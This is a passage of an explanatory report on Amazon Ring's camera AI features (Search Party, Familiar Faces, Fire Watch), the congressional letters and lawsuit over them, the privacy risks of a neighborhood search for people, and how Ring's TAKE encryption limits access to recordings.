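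Amazon defends its use of facial recognition by saying that the technology is common in smart security cameras and that customers therefore expect it. Amazon also says that Familiar Faces automatically removes the reference data for a face after 30 days if the owner hasn't named it. Markey left this out when he wrote that owners may keep face scans indefinitely, which is true only of people they have named.

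A thirty-day limit is better than none, but the person has still been scanned without consent. EFF argues that many state privacy laws require a company to get the consent of the person it scans. In its questions to Ring, EFF cited reports that Amazon would not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their biometric laws. If those reports are right, Amazon can withhold the feature where the law protects passersby, and leaving consent to camera owners elsewhere is a business decision.

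This part of the dispute is mostly about Familiar Faces. Search Party doesn't recognize faces, so passersby have much less reason to object to it while it looks only for dogs. But they can't opt out of either feature, and they would have no more say if Ring later extended Search Party to people.

### What lawmakers asked, and what Ring answered

Markey received his most detailed reply before the leak. On October 31, 2025, he sent Amazon a list of questions about facial recognition, and Brian Huseman, its vice president of public policy, answered on November 21. As well as explaining how long Ring keeps face data, Huseman wrote that the company:

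- has no mechanism for giving police access to live video
- doesn't share biometric data through the service that public agencies use to post on Neighbors
- normally notifies account owners before it discloses their information in response to a legal demand
- doesn't train its models on customers' biometric data, except where participants have expressly agreed, for example in beta trials

Huseman was less forthcoming on some other questions. Markey had asked whether outside auditors had examined Ring's biometric practices, and Huseman described only reviews by Ring's own teams. He wrote that Ring tests facial recognition across demographic groups but doesn't publish the detailed results, so outsiders can't judge how often it misidentifies people.

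Huseman also said that 2,723 police departments and 626 fire departments were on the Neighbors service, along with 157 other organizations, including community art centers and theater groups. By Markey's count, there were 2,161 police departments in 2022. These figures don't show how many agencies can ask for video, because police also need an Axon Evidence account to do that.

Markey wrote to Jassy again on February 11, 2026, three days after the Super Bowl. He urged Amazon to discontinue Familiar Faces, but this time he asked no questions and set no deadline. He cited the public reaction to the advertisement as proof that Americans opposed the technology. The reaction doesn't prove this, because people who complain online aren't a representative sample. He also described Familiar Faces and Search Party as if they used the same image recognition technology. A week later, Ring implicitly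 denied this in a statement saying that Search Party uses detection technology built specifically for finding dogs. Amazon doesn't appear to have replied publicly to this letter.

After the leak, Congressman Krishnamoorthi made seven requests in his letter of February 26, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Raises Alarm Over Ring’s New AI “Search Party” Feature* (2026). He asked for detailed explanations of how Ring classifies and tracks what its cameras record, whether it trains AI on personal information, and how it responds to ICE and other agencies. He also asked for Ring's policies on police access, any agreements with federal or state law enforcement, and a description of the footage it shares with Flock.

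Ring had already answered some of this publicly by denying that Flock or ICE had received video from it. A formal reply with documents would be more convincing than those denials, particularly on federal contracts.

Ring had published nothing that answered the fourth request, for internal records on using its features to identify individuals. That request is the most directly relevant to the leaked email.

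No reply from Ring to Krishnamoorthi appears to be public, though the company may have answered him privately. He set a two-week deadline but had little power to enforce it, because as the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of a House oversight subcommittee, he couldn't issue a subpoena on his own. He wrote that he had raised privacy concerns with Ring in 2020 and was "disturbed" that it had not put stronger protections in place since.

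Four days before the leak, Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, doubted that pressure of this kind would be enough. In comments to The Guardian, reprinted in EPIC's *The problem with doorbell cams* (2026), he said Ring was "just trying to protect its bottom line" and worried that, without new federal protections, it would keep expanding its surveillance capabilities.

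## What else Search Party looks for, and what a search for people would require

By December 2026, Ring's neighborhood search covered only dogs and wildfires. Ring had announced a British launch for the dog search and still appeared to be planning a search for cats. Siminoff had talked about looking for missing children and people with dementia, but he hadn't committed Ring to it.

### Wildfires

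Fire Watch depends on Watch Duty, a nonprofit that monitors and reports wildfires. According to Ring's *Fire Watch*, Watch Duty sends Ring the location of each new fire it identifies, which determines the search area. Ring users there get an alert, and their outdoor cameras start looking for smoke and flames. If a camera spots any, its owner gets another alert. Owners can also share periodic still images, which Watch Duty may publish along with the location. The cameras stop looking when the emergency ends.

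The basic fire alerts are free, but Ring analyzes video only for subscribers. Ring tells customers that Fire Watch gives "early warning signs" and that it "is not an early alert system". The second description is more accurate, because Ring starts analyzing video only after somebody has reported a fire. Fire Watch can warn an owner that a known fire is getting close, but it won't detect a new one.

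Ring announced Fire Watch in January 2026, a year after the Los Angeles fires, and donated $1 million to Watch Duty. The rollout began in early March, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Ring Fire Watch rollout draws wildfire protection scrutiny*, so most customers probably didn't have the feature yet when Siminoff's email leaked. Ring activated it during more than 100 fires in the initial period, but that count doesn't measure how often it helped.

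Like the dog search, Fire Watch is on by default for eligible outdoor cameras in the United States. It is much less of a privacy problem because the software looks for smoke and doesn't need to tell one person from another. The main risk to passersby is appearing in a still image that an owner has agreed to publish.

### Cats and the British launch

According to AARP, Ring's promised cat search was on the company's product road map, but Ring doesn't appear to have launched it. The company hasn't explained the delay, but cats may be harder to search for than dogs. Many wander without being lost, and the software would have to tell a missing tabby from other tabbies nearby.

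Ring set the British launch for October 21, 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Amazon Ring Is Coming for Your Neighbourhood WhatsApp Group* (2026). Wilmot still called the feature Search Party for Dogs. Ring offers Fire Watch only in the United States and Familiar Faces only in the United States and Canada, so it planned to offer Britain a dog search without facial recognition.

### Missing children and people with dementia

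Siminoff told pogueman in February that he had toyed with a similar search for missing children and for the subjects of Silver Alerts, which are public notices about missing older people, often with dementia. Pogue puts the number of Silver Alerts at about 2,500 a year. Siminoff thought it made particular sense in places like Minnesota, where someone who wanders off in winter is in danger from the cold. Camera owners would choose whether to send a clip to the family, as they do for lost dogs.

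He said Ring wasn't working on this at the time. Ring lists Neighbors, Search Party for Dogs and Fire Watch as its community features, and none of them automatically searches for a missing person.

Siminoff wanted to consider unintended consequences first, and these probably include a risk that rarely arises with lost dogs. People sometimes go missing on purpose, and the person who reports them may be the one they are running from. The feature would be dangerous if a violent husband could upload a photo of his wife and use the neighborhood's cameras to search for her.

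Ring could avoid much of the risk from abusive relatives by copying Fire Watch, which starts only when an outside organization reports an emergency and covers a limited area for a limited time. For missing people, that organization would usually be the police. But this would bring the search closer to what Ring's critics fear, because the police could start an automatic search of private cameras. With Community Requests, they can only ask owners to look.

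### How a search for a person would work

Siminoff has described the dog software only in outline, but a search like this generally has four steps:

1. **Detection.** The software finds the parts of the video that contain a dog, or whatever class of thing it is looking for.
2. **Description.** A model converts each image of a dog into a list of numbers. Its developers train it so that two pictures of the same dog produce similar numbers and pictures of different dogs produce different ones.
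3. **Matching.** The software compares the numbers for the missing dog's photo with those for the dogs seen by nearby cameras, and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. **Alerting.** If a score is above a set threshold, the camera's owner gets an alert.

Ring cameras already send alerts when they detect a person, so detection would work for people immediately. Ring could also reuse the lost pet post, the limits on area and time, the alerts and the buttons for sharing a clip. The arithmetic for comparing two lists of numbers is also the same whether they describe a dog or a person.

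Ring would have to train or buy a re-identification model for the description step, because software trained to distinguish fur patterns can't tell two men in dark coats apart. Training such a model usually takes many pictures of the same people from different angles and in different light. Amazon has told Senator Markey that it doesn't train on customers' biometric data without express consent, so Ring would probably need volunteers, licensed data or somebody else's model.

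Re-identification models rely heavily on clothing, so they are better suited to finding a child who went missing two hours ago than to helping police find a burglar a week later. The child is probably still wearing the same jacket, which the parents can describe, while the burglar has probably changed clothes.

High scores in re-identification research can also make a neighborhood search seem more reliable than it would be. Researchers commonly measure how often the software ranks a picture of the right person first in a collection known to contain one. In a real search, the missing person may not have passed any of the cameras. The software then has to reject everyone the cameras record, and each person is another chance for a false match.

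### How many alerts would be wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 500 cameras take part in a search for one day, the missing dog or person passes ten of them, and the software catches nine of those ten sightings. Its false match rate is 0.1 percent, meaning that it wrongly reports a match for one in every thousand other dogs or people it checks.

If each camera sees ten dogs a day, the software checks 5,000 sightings and sends nine correct alerts and about five false ones, so about 64 percent of its alerts are right. If each camera sees 200 people a day, the same software checks 100,000 sightings and sends nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 percent are right.

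| Illustration | Sightings checked | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 10 per camera | 5,000 | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| People, 200 per camera | 100,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| People, 20 per camera | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| People, 200 per camera, stricter threshold | 100,000 | 10 | 6 | 38% |

The software is equally accurate in the first two rows. Its results are much worse for people only because there are more of them who could be mistaken for the right one. To reach 64 percent for people, as it does for dogs, it would need a false match rate twenty times lower.

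The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the number of passersby. Two hundred people a day is a busy street, and on a quiet one with 20 the share rises to nearly half. Searching fewer cameras or a shorter period would also raise it by reducing the number of people checked, provided the person sought appears in the footage searched.

Ring could also raise the threshold. In the last row, I assume that doing so would cut false matches by a factor of ten but lose three of the nine correct alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the search. The family of a missing child would probably accept a hundred false alerts to get three more real sightings.

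A false alert about a dog wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, but a false alert about a person shows a camera owner a clip of a stranger as a possible match. If the search is for a burglar, the owner might call the police.

The software would also misidentify some people more often than others. A man who resembles the suspect and wears a similar coat could set off one camera after another on his way to work. EFF points out that facial recognition has had higher error rates for certain groups, most prominently dark-skinned women, so they would be misidentified more often if the software used faces.

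### What Ring's existing tools can do

Ring already has two tools that help owners find people in their own video. One is Video Search, which owners can use when they answer a Community Request. It finds anyone who fits a typed description rather than recognizing a particular person.

Familiar Faces recognizes particular people. When someone is close enough for the camera to see their face clearly, the software adds them to a library as a "New Face". The owner can then name them, and later alerts use that name, as in "Chris at Front Door". The owner can also filter saved videos by person to find all the recordings of Chris, according to Ring's *Familiar Faces*. This is already a search for a person, limited to one household's cameras.

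The feature is off by default, requires certain paid plans and doesn't work with end-to-end encryption. A library holds up to 50 profiles, and only the account owner can manage it.

Distance is the most important limit on using face recognition for a neighborhood search. Ring's 2K and 4K cameras recognize faces up to 9 to 13 feet away, and its 1080p cameras only up to about 6 feet. Recognition works best when people walk straight toward the camera, and masks, sunglasses, poor light and fast movement make it worse. It therefore suits visitors at a front door, but would miss most people on the sidewalk, including a lost child who didn't approach a house.

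In November 2025, Ring told EFF that Familiar Faces would be available on its 2K and 4K devices. Its help page now also lists 13 compatible 1080p models, including some older doorbells. EFF also asked Ring to promise that the feature would always stay off by default, but Ring replied only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces".

Ring removes an unnamed New Face after 30 days only if the cameras haven't recognized that person again in the meantime. A mail carrier who comes every day could stay in the library for as long as the feature is on, without the owner ever naming them. If the owner deletes the profile, the camera can add the carrier again on the next visit, so even the house-by-house deletion requests that Markey objected to might not work for long.

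### The lawsuit over Familiar Faces

On June 1, 2026, Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle over Ring's facial recognition feature, Familiar Faces. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face the feature has captured without consent. According to Recording Law's *Amazon Ring Sued Over "Familiar Faces" Facial Recognition* (2026), Sigwalt has never bought a Ring device and alleges that Ring scanned his face when he visited friends and relatives who use the feature.

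He is seeking at least $5 million for the class, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Ring Sued Over Facial Recognition Feature in Latest Privacy Concern* (2026). Federal courts generally hear class actions of this kind only if more than $5 million is at stake, so the figure is a poor guide to what the plaintiffs hope to win.

Sigwalt is at a disadvantage because he lives in Virginia rather than a state like Illinois. Illinois requires companies to get informed written consent before they collect biometric identifiers, including scans of face geometry, and lets residents sue. Texas also requires consent for commercial purposes, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. Portland, Oregon, bans private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces in any of these places or in Quebec, citing "specific legislation."

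Virginia has no equivalent of the Illinois law, so Sigwalt had to rely on more general laws. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* lists claims under Virginia's consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime statutes, and claims for intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. Sigwalt also argues that Ring has no adequate policy on collecting face data from minors. That complaint would matter more in a search for a missing child, because facial recognition software would have to scan other children's faces to find the right one.

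His lawyers at Hagens Berman also allege that Amazon keeps face data for up to six months even if nobody has saved the person's profile. This conflicts with the 30 days on Ring's help page. The longer period may come from Ring's answers to EFF, where Ring wrote that it would keep unnamed profiles for the customer's video storage period, between 30 and 180 days. Amazon gave Markey the 30-day figure later the same month.

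In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) summarizes two of their arguments: the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their faces, and they can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized.

Passersby would struggle to answer the argument about proof, because only Ring and the camera's owner know whether the feature was on. People suing Google over a similar feature on its Nest cameras say the company made it "virtually impossible" for them to find out which devices had scanned them, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). Sigwalt is in a slightly better position because he can ask his friends whether the feature was on.

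The argument about state law seems stronger. Virginia could have passed a law like Illinois's and hasn't. But legislators write general consumer protection laws partly to cover practices they didn't foresee.

Hagens Berman now lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon.com*, with an amended complaint. SmarterArticles reported that, as of early November, no court had certified a class or found Amazon or Google liable. If the plaintiffs win, Ring could hardly turn on a neighborhood face search by default, but if they lose, bystanders in states like Virginia would have less hope of stopping one in court.

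### Whether Ring could join the pieces

EFF and the ACLU both worry that Ring could combine what it already has into a search for people, but they describe different searches.

The search for people that EFF described would use faces. EFF asked Ring about listing every camera that has detected a particular person, a capability Amazon says it lacks. It called this very similar to Search Party, "except for humans, not dogs", and asked whether Amazon had discussed the capability with law enforcement. Ring answered "No", one of its plainest answers to EFF, though it gave only that word in reply to both questions.

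EFF's concern has some technical basis. Ring processes faces in the cloud, not on the camera, so face data from different households is already on Amazon's servers. Ring could start comparing faces across households without replacing any cameras, but it would have to connect libraries it now keeps separate, build a way to search them all at once, and persuade many more owners to turn on Familiar Faces, or turn it on for them.

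Ring's best defense is that it has deliberately kept the libraries separate. It told EFF that it isolates its databases, and *Introducing Familiar Faces* promises customers that their face data "stays private to your account". Ring could change the design, but that would break a published promise about biometric data, and regulators can punish companies for that. Ring would also have to exclude the places where Familiar Faces is unavailable.

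Even then, because recognition works only at short range, such a search would mostly find the doors a person had approached. That would reveal a lot about a courier, a political canvasser or somebody visiting a friend. It would be much less useful for following a person down a street, which is what many viewers of the Super Bowl advertisement imagined.

The ACLU's example, a search for people wearing T-shirts with certain political messages, would be easier to build. It needs no facial recognition or re-identification, because anyone wearing such a shirt counts as a match. Ring could build most of it by running something like Video Search across a neighborhood's cameras instead of one owner's. False matches would also be less of a problem, since the software would only have to read the shirt, not distinguish its wearer from thousands of other people. Laws about face geometry probably wouldn't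 apply.

Nothing Ring has published suggests that it plans such a search, and it would have an obvious commercial reason not to offer one, since customers smashed their cameras over a feature that looks for dogs. But the obstacles to a search by clothing are mostly Ring's own policies and its fear of another backlash. The claim in *Inc.* that moving from dogs to people would take no major technical leap is therefore about right for finding people who match a description, but overstated for finding one particular person among everyone who walks past.

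## Ring's new encryption and its bearing on a wider search

On August 26, 2026, Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which limits how long Ring holds the keys to its customers' recordings. This could be a technical obstacle to a wider search. Ring could probably still search the past day's video across a whole neighborhood, but searching older video would be much harder unless Ring keeps a searchable record of what its AI found when the video was new.

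### How TAKE works

Ring's previous default encrypts video on its way to the cloud and in storage, but Ring's cloud services can decrypt it. TAKE adds a layer of encryption with keys that change every five minutes.

Ring's technical paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) explains who gets these keys. Ring based the system on Messaging Layer Security, an open standard for encrypting group conversations. Each camera has its own group, whose members are the camera, the owner's phones, tablets and browsers, and the devices of anyone who shares the camera. Under TAKE, the group also has a member that represents Ring's cloud. That member can work out the keys too, so Ring doesn't have to ask the owner for them while the video is new.

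Newer cameras encrypt video with TAKE before it leaves the house. Older ones can't, so Ring's servers apply TAKE when the video arrives. Ring says the result is the same, which is roughly true of the stored file, but Ring receives an older camera's video before TAKE protects it.

Ring's cloud keeps its encryption keys in an enclave, an isolated part of Amazon's cloud with no permanent storage and no way for an operator to log in. When a feature such as Smart Alerts, Video Search or Video Descriptions needs to analyze a recording, the enclave releases the keys for it. The feature's own servers then decrypt the video and overwrite the keys in memory when they finish. Ring's announcement compares the enclave to "a sealed vault", which is a fair description of where Ring keeps the keys, but the servers decrypt the video outside the enclave. Ring is exploring a version in which the servers that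 analyze video would also have to run inside enclaves.

Ring destroys its copy of each key after 24 hours. It runs the secret behind the key through a one-way function and keeps only the output, from which nobody can feasibly recover the old secret. The database has no backups. Because Ring deletes keys continuously, it always holds the keys to roughly the last day of video.

The owner's devices keep the lasting copy of the encryption key. Owners who lose all their devices can restore access in several ways, including a twelve-word passphrase. If they lose those recovery options too, their old recordings are gone for good, because Ring has no copy of the key. Ring cites no outside audit in the paper, so customers have to trust that it built the system as described.

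### One clip's first day and after

Suppose a doorbell films a stray dog on a Monday afternoon, and the owner has TAKE and a subscription that stores recordings.

- Monday, 3:02 p.m.: The camera encrypts the clip and sends it to Ring, whose enclave can derive the same key.
- A few moments later: Ring's servers decrypt the clip for whichever AI features are active. They might send an alert or write a description of the dog.
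- Monday evening: A neighbor reports a missing dog. Ring still has the key, so Search Party could presumably check the clip.
- Tuesday, shortly after 3 p.m.: Ring deletes its copy of the key. The encrypted clip stays in storage, for up to 180 days.
- The following Monday: The owner opens the clip. The app sends Ring the key so that it can adjust the video to the owner's connection, and Ring discards the key afterward.

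So even watching an old clip gives Ring the key again for a short time. Ring says its cloud can't fetch a key from the app, and that the app sends one only in response to something the customer chose to do. In the announcement, Ring compares this to lending a handyman a house key and getting it back when the job is done. The comparison fits the second Monday but not the first, when Ring already had a copy of the key.

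### The three settings compared

Owners of newer cameras can instead turn on end-to-end encryption (E2EE) for each camera separately. This removes Ring's cloud from the camera's group, so Ring never has the keys.

| Setting | Can Ring view stored video? | Do AI features work? | Does Search Party work? | What could Ring hand over under a warrant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Video and account information |
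| TAKE | Its servers can decrypt it for 24 hours, and later only with a key from the owner's app | Yes, though some may arrive during the rollout | Probably (inference) | Account information and encrypted video files |
| End-to-end encryption | No | Not those that need Ring's cloud | Probably not (inference) | Account information, but no viewable video |

Ring doesn't mention Search Party in the paper. The two inferences are based on Ring's explanation that the feature looks for matches in an owner's recordings. If that search runs in Ring's cloud, as Video Search does, Search Party needs keys that Ring has under TAKE but not under E2EE.

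E2EE now disables fewer features than it used to. Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)* lists round-the-clock recording among the features that the old version disabled, and the new version keeps it. But owners still have to give up Video Search, cloud-based alerts and sharing a camera with other users, which is a big loss for a family with one doorbell.

### What police could get

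Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* now state that the company can access a video only if neither TAKE nor E2EE protects it. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Ring would also provide the encrypted video files in response to a valid demand. Investigators could still use those files if they got the keys from the owner's phone.

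The guidelines make no exception for the first 24 hours, when Ring's own servers can decrypt the video. Ring presumably means that it can't extract a readable copy for police, because the enclave releases keys only to approved services. This is believable given how Ring set up those services, but Ring could write another one that exports video. It doesn't say in the paper how it would respond if a court ordered it to do so.

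Police can still go to the owner for video protected by E2EE, according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*, and the same applies to TAKE. Investigators would then have to find out which houses have useful video and deal with each owner separately.

Joining TAKE affects only new recordings, so Ring may still be able to read an owner's older ones. An owner who stores video for 180 days could have readable recordings on Ring's servers for almost six months after joining.

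### Searching the last day of video

If Search Party works under TAKE, a neighborhood search of new video requires no action from the camera owners. Ring gives its cloud services access to keys for the features "active on the customer's account", and Search Party is active unless the owner turns it off.

A search for people could work the same way, since the keys would open the same recordings whether Ring's software was looking for a dog or a person. Ring says it authorizes each service only for the narrow operations its feature requires, so it would have to authorize the new search. But if Ring turned that search on by default too, TAKE, as Ring describes it, would give the search the keys.

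A feature can be active without the owner having chosen it. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*, written before TAKE, criticizes Ring for automatically enrolling new doorbell owners in a 30-day trial of its AI plan, which sends their footage to Ring for processing whether or not they have made an informed decision. Under TAKE, Ring would hold the keys for only a day, but it would still analyze video from owners on such a trial by default.

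One day of video is enough for many searches, since a dog or a child who went missing this morning will be in today's recordings. A search could continue for weeks if the dog's owner kept renewing it, because Ring gets the keys to each new recording as the cameras make it. Ring would gradually lose access only to the earlier recordings.

### Searching older video

Police often need to look further back. In the Brown University case, the tip about the car reached them three days after the shooting. If every camera nearby had used TAKE, Ring would already have deleted its keys to video from the afternoon of the shooting. It could have searched the recordings only with keys from the owners' apps.

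Ring could ask every owner in the area to let its software check their recordings from a certain afternoon, and the apps of those who agreed could supply the keys. Ring describes something similar in the paper, where an owner authorizes a feature to process past recordings. This would resemble a Community Request, except that AI would search the recordings. Far fewer cameras would probably take part than in a search that starts automatically, and the owners would know about it beforehand.

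This is a significant protection because Ring would hold the keys to only about one day of video, even if the owner kept 180 days. Ring could not search a neighborhood's July video in December if the cameras were already using TAKE in July.

The larger gap is in what Ring keeps after it deletes the keys. In the paper's example, Ring processes a new video during the first day to support Video Search, before the owner has searched for anything. Ring would have little reason to do this unless it saved the results. Ring also advertises on its privacy page that Video Search covers up to 180 days of recordings. Most likely, the software makes an index of what each clip contains and searches it later, though the paper doesn't describe one. The app could instead send Ring months of keys for every search, but that would be slow and Ring would have to analyze the same video repeatedly.

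If Ring can read such an index, it could find every camera that recorded a man in a red jacket last month without decrypting any video. It would need the owner's help only to watch the clips. How much this matters depends on whether Ring encrypts the index with keys that only the owner holds, and on how long Ring stores the index. Ring answers neither question in the paper, which is about encrypting video.

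Ring might also have to provide saved video descriptions under a warrant. It says that where TAKE is on, it can provide only the encrypted files and "non-video information", such as basic subscriber details. That wording doesn't clearly exclude written descriptions of videos, and Ring should say whether it would hand them over.

Ring could also change its software to get the keys. A reader commented on Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police* that nothing stops the company from pushing an update that makes devices send back their keys. This is a fair point about almost any encrypted product whose maker also writes the app, including one with E2EE. But Ring would have to break an explicit promise to do this, and outside researchers might catch it. Ring could search a saved index, however, without changing anything on its customers' devices.

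A neighborhood search would still be possible even with E2EE. Consumer Reports points out that Apple's HomeKit Secure Video encrypts recordings end to end and still alerts owners to people, packages, animals and vehicles. It does this with a hub in the customer's home. Ring could similarly send a description of a missing dog, or of a person, to each camera and have the camera look for a match before encrypting the video. Nothing in the paper suggests that Ring plans this, and many of its cameras may not be powerful enough.

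### Outside assessments

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Cold TAKE*, give EFF's view that the system might add "a speed bump" to accessing full video but falls well short of the privacy people should demand from a home camera. That is about right for new video, since a search could run as soon as a camera records something. It seems too dismissive for older video, which Ring can open by itself today but would need the owner's help to open with the new encryption.

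EFF prefers end-to-end encryption (E2EE). In an earlier campaign, it asked Ring and other companies to expand E2EE or make it the default, and TAKE does neither. CyberInsider says the system's main privacy trade-off is that Ring can still decrypt video. PPC Land's *Ring drops its copy of video keys as TAKE becomes default* is more sympathetic to Ring's reasons, noting that the product's value depends on cloud processing that E2EE would prevent. Apple's system avoids some of that trade-off, but customers have to buy a hub.

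TAKE may protect better against snooping employees than against a neighborhood search. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption that could limit what it can* cites the Federal Trade Commission's allegation that a former Ring employee viewed thousands of videos belonging to female customers. If the new system works as described, an employee couldn't browse old recordings that way, and the enclave would make new ones much harder to open.

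Another Slashdot reader saw a business reason for the change. The reader argued that a company is better off being unable to read the data it stores, because warrants and subpoenas for that data keep coming and are expensive to answer. On this view, Ring benefits from TAKE even if its critics remain unconvinced.

### Search Party and the rollout

Ring didn't present TAKE as a response to the dispute over Search Party. Its announcement doesn't mention the feature, the leaked emails or the police. Ring says only that it is "constantly listening to what matters most to our customers". Gizmodo made the connection by recounting the Super Bowl advertisement and the canceled Flock integration in its story. Bonk (2026) attributed a motive to Ring in the headline, *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns*.

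The backlash may well have influenced the decision or the timing. But Ring had to develop its own encrypted video format and new camera software for TAKE, and six months would be a short time to do both, so the work may have started before the advertisement aired.

TAKE is not yet the default for everyone. Ring planned to introduce it in phases from September and to notify customers when they could enroll. Its privacy page still describes the system as "being rolled out gradually", and Ring has announced no completion date. It also does not appear to have published how many cameras use TAKE. Customers still waiting have the previous default unless they turn on E2EE. Under that default, Ring's servers can open their recordings for as long as Ring stores them.
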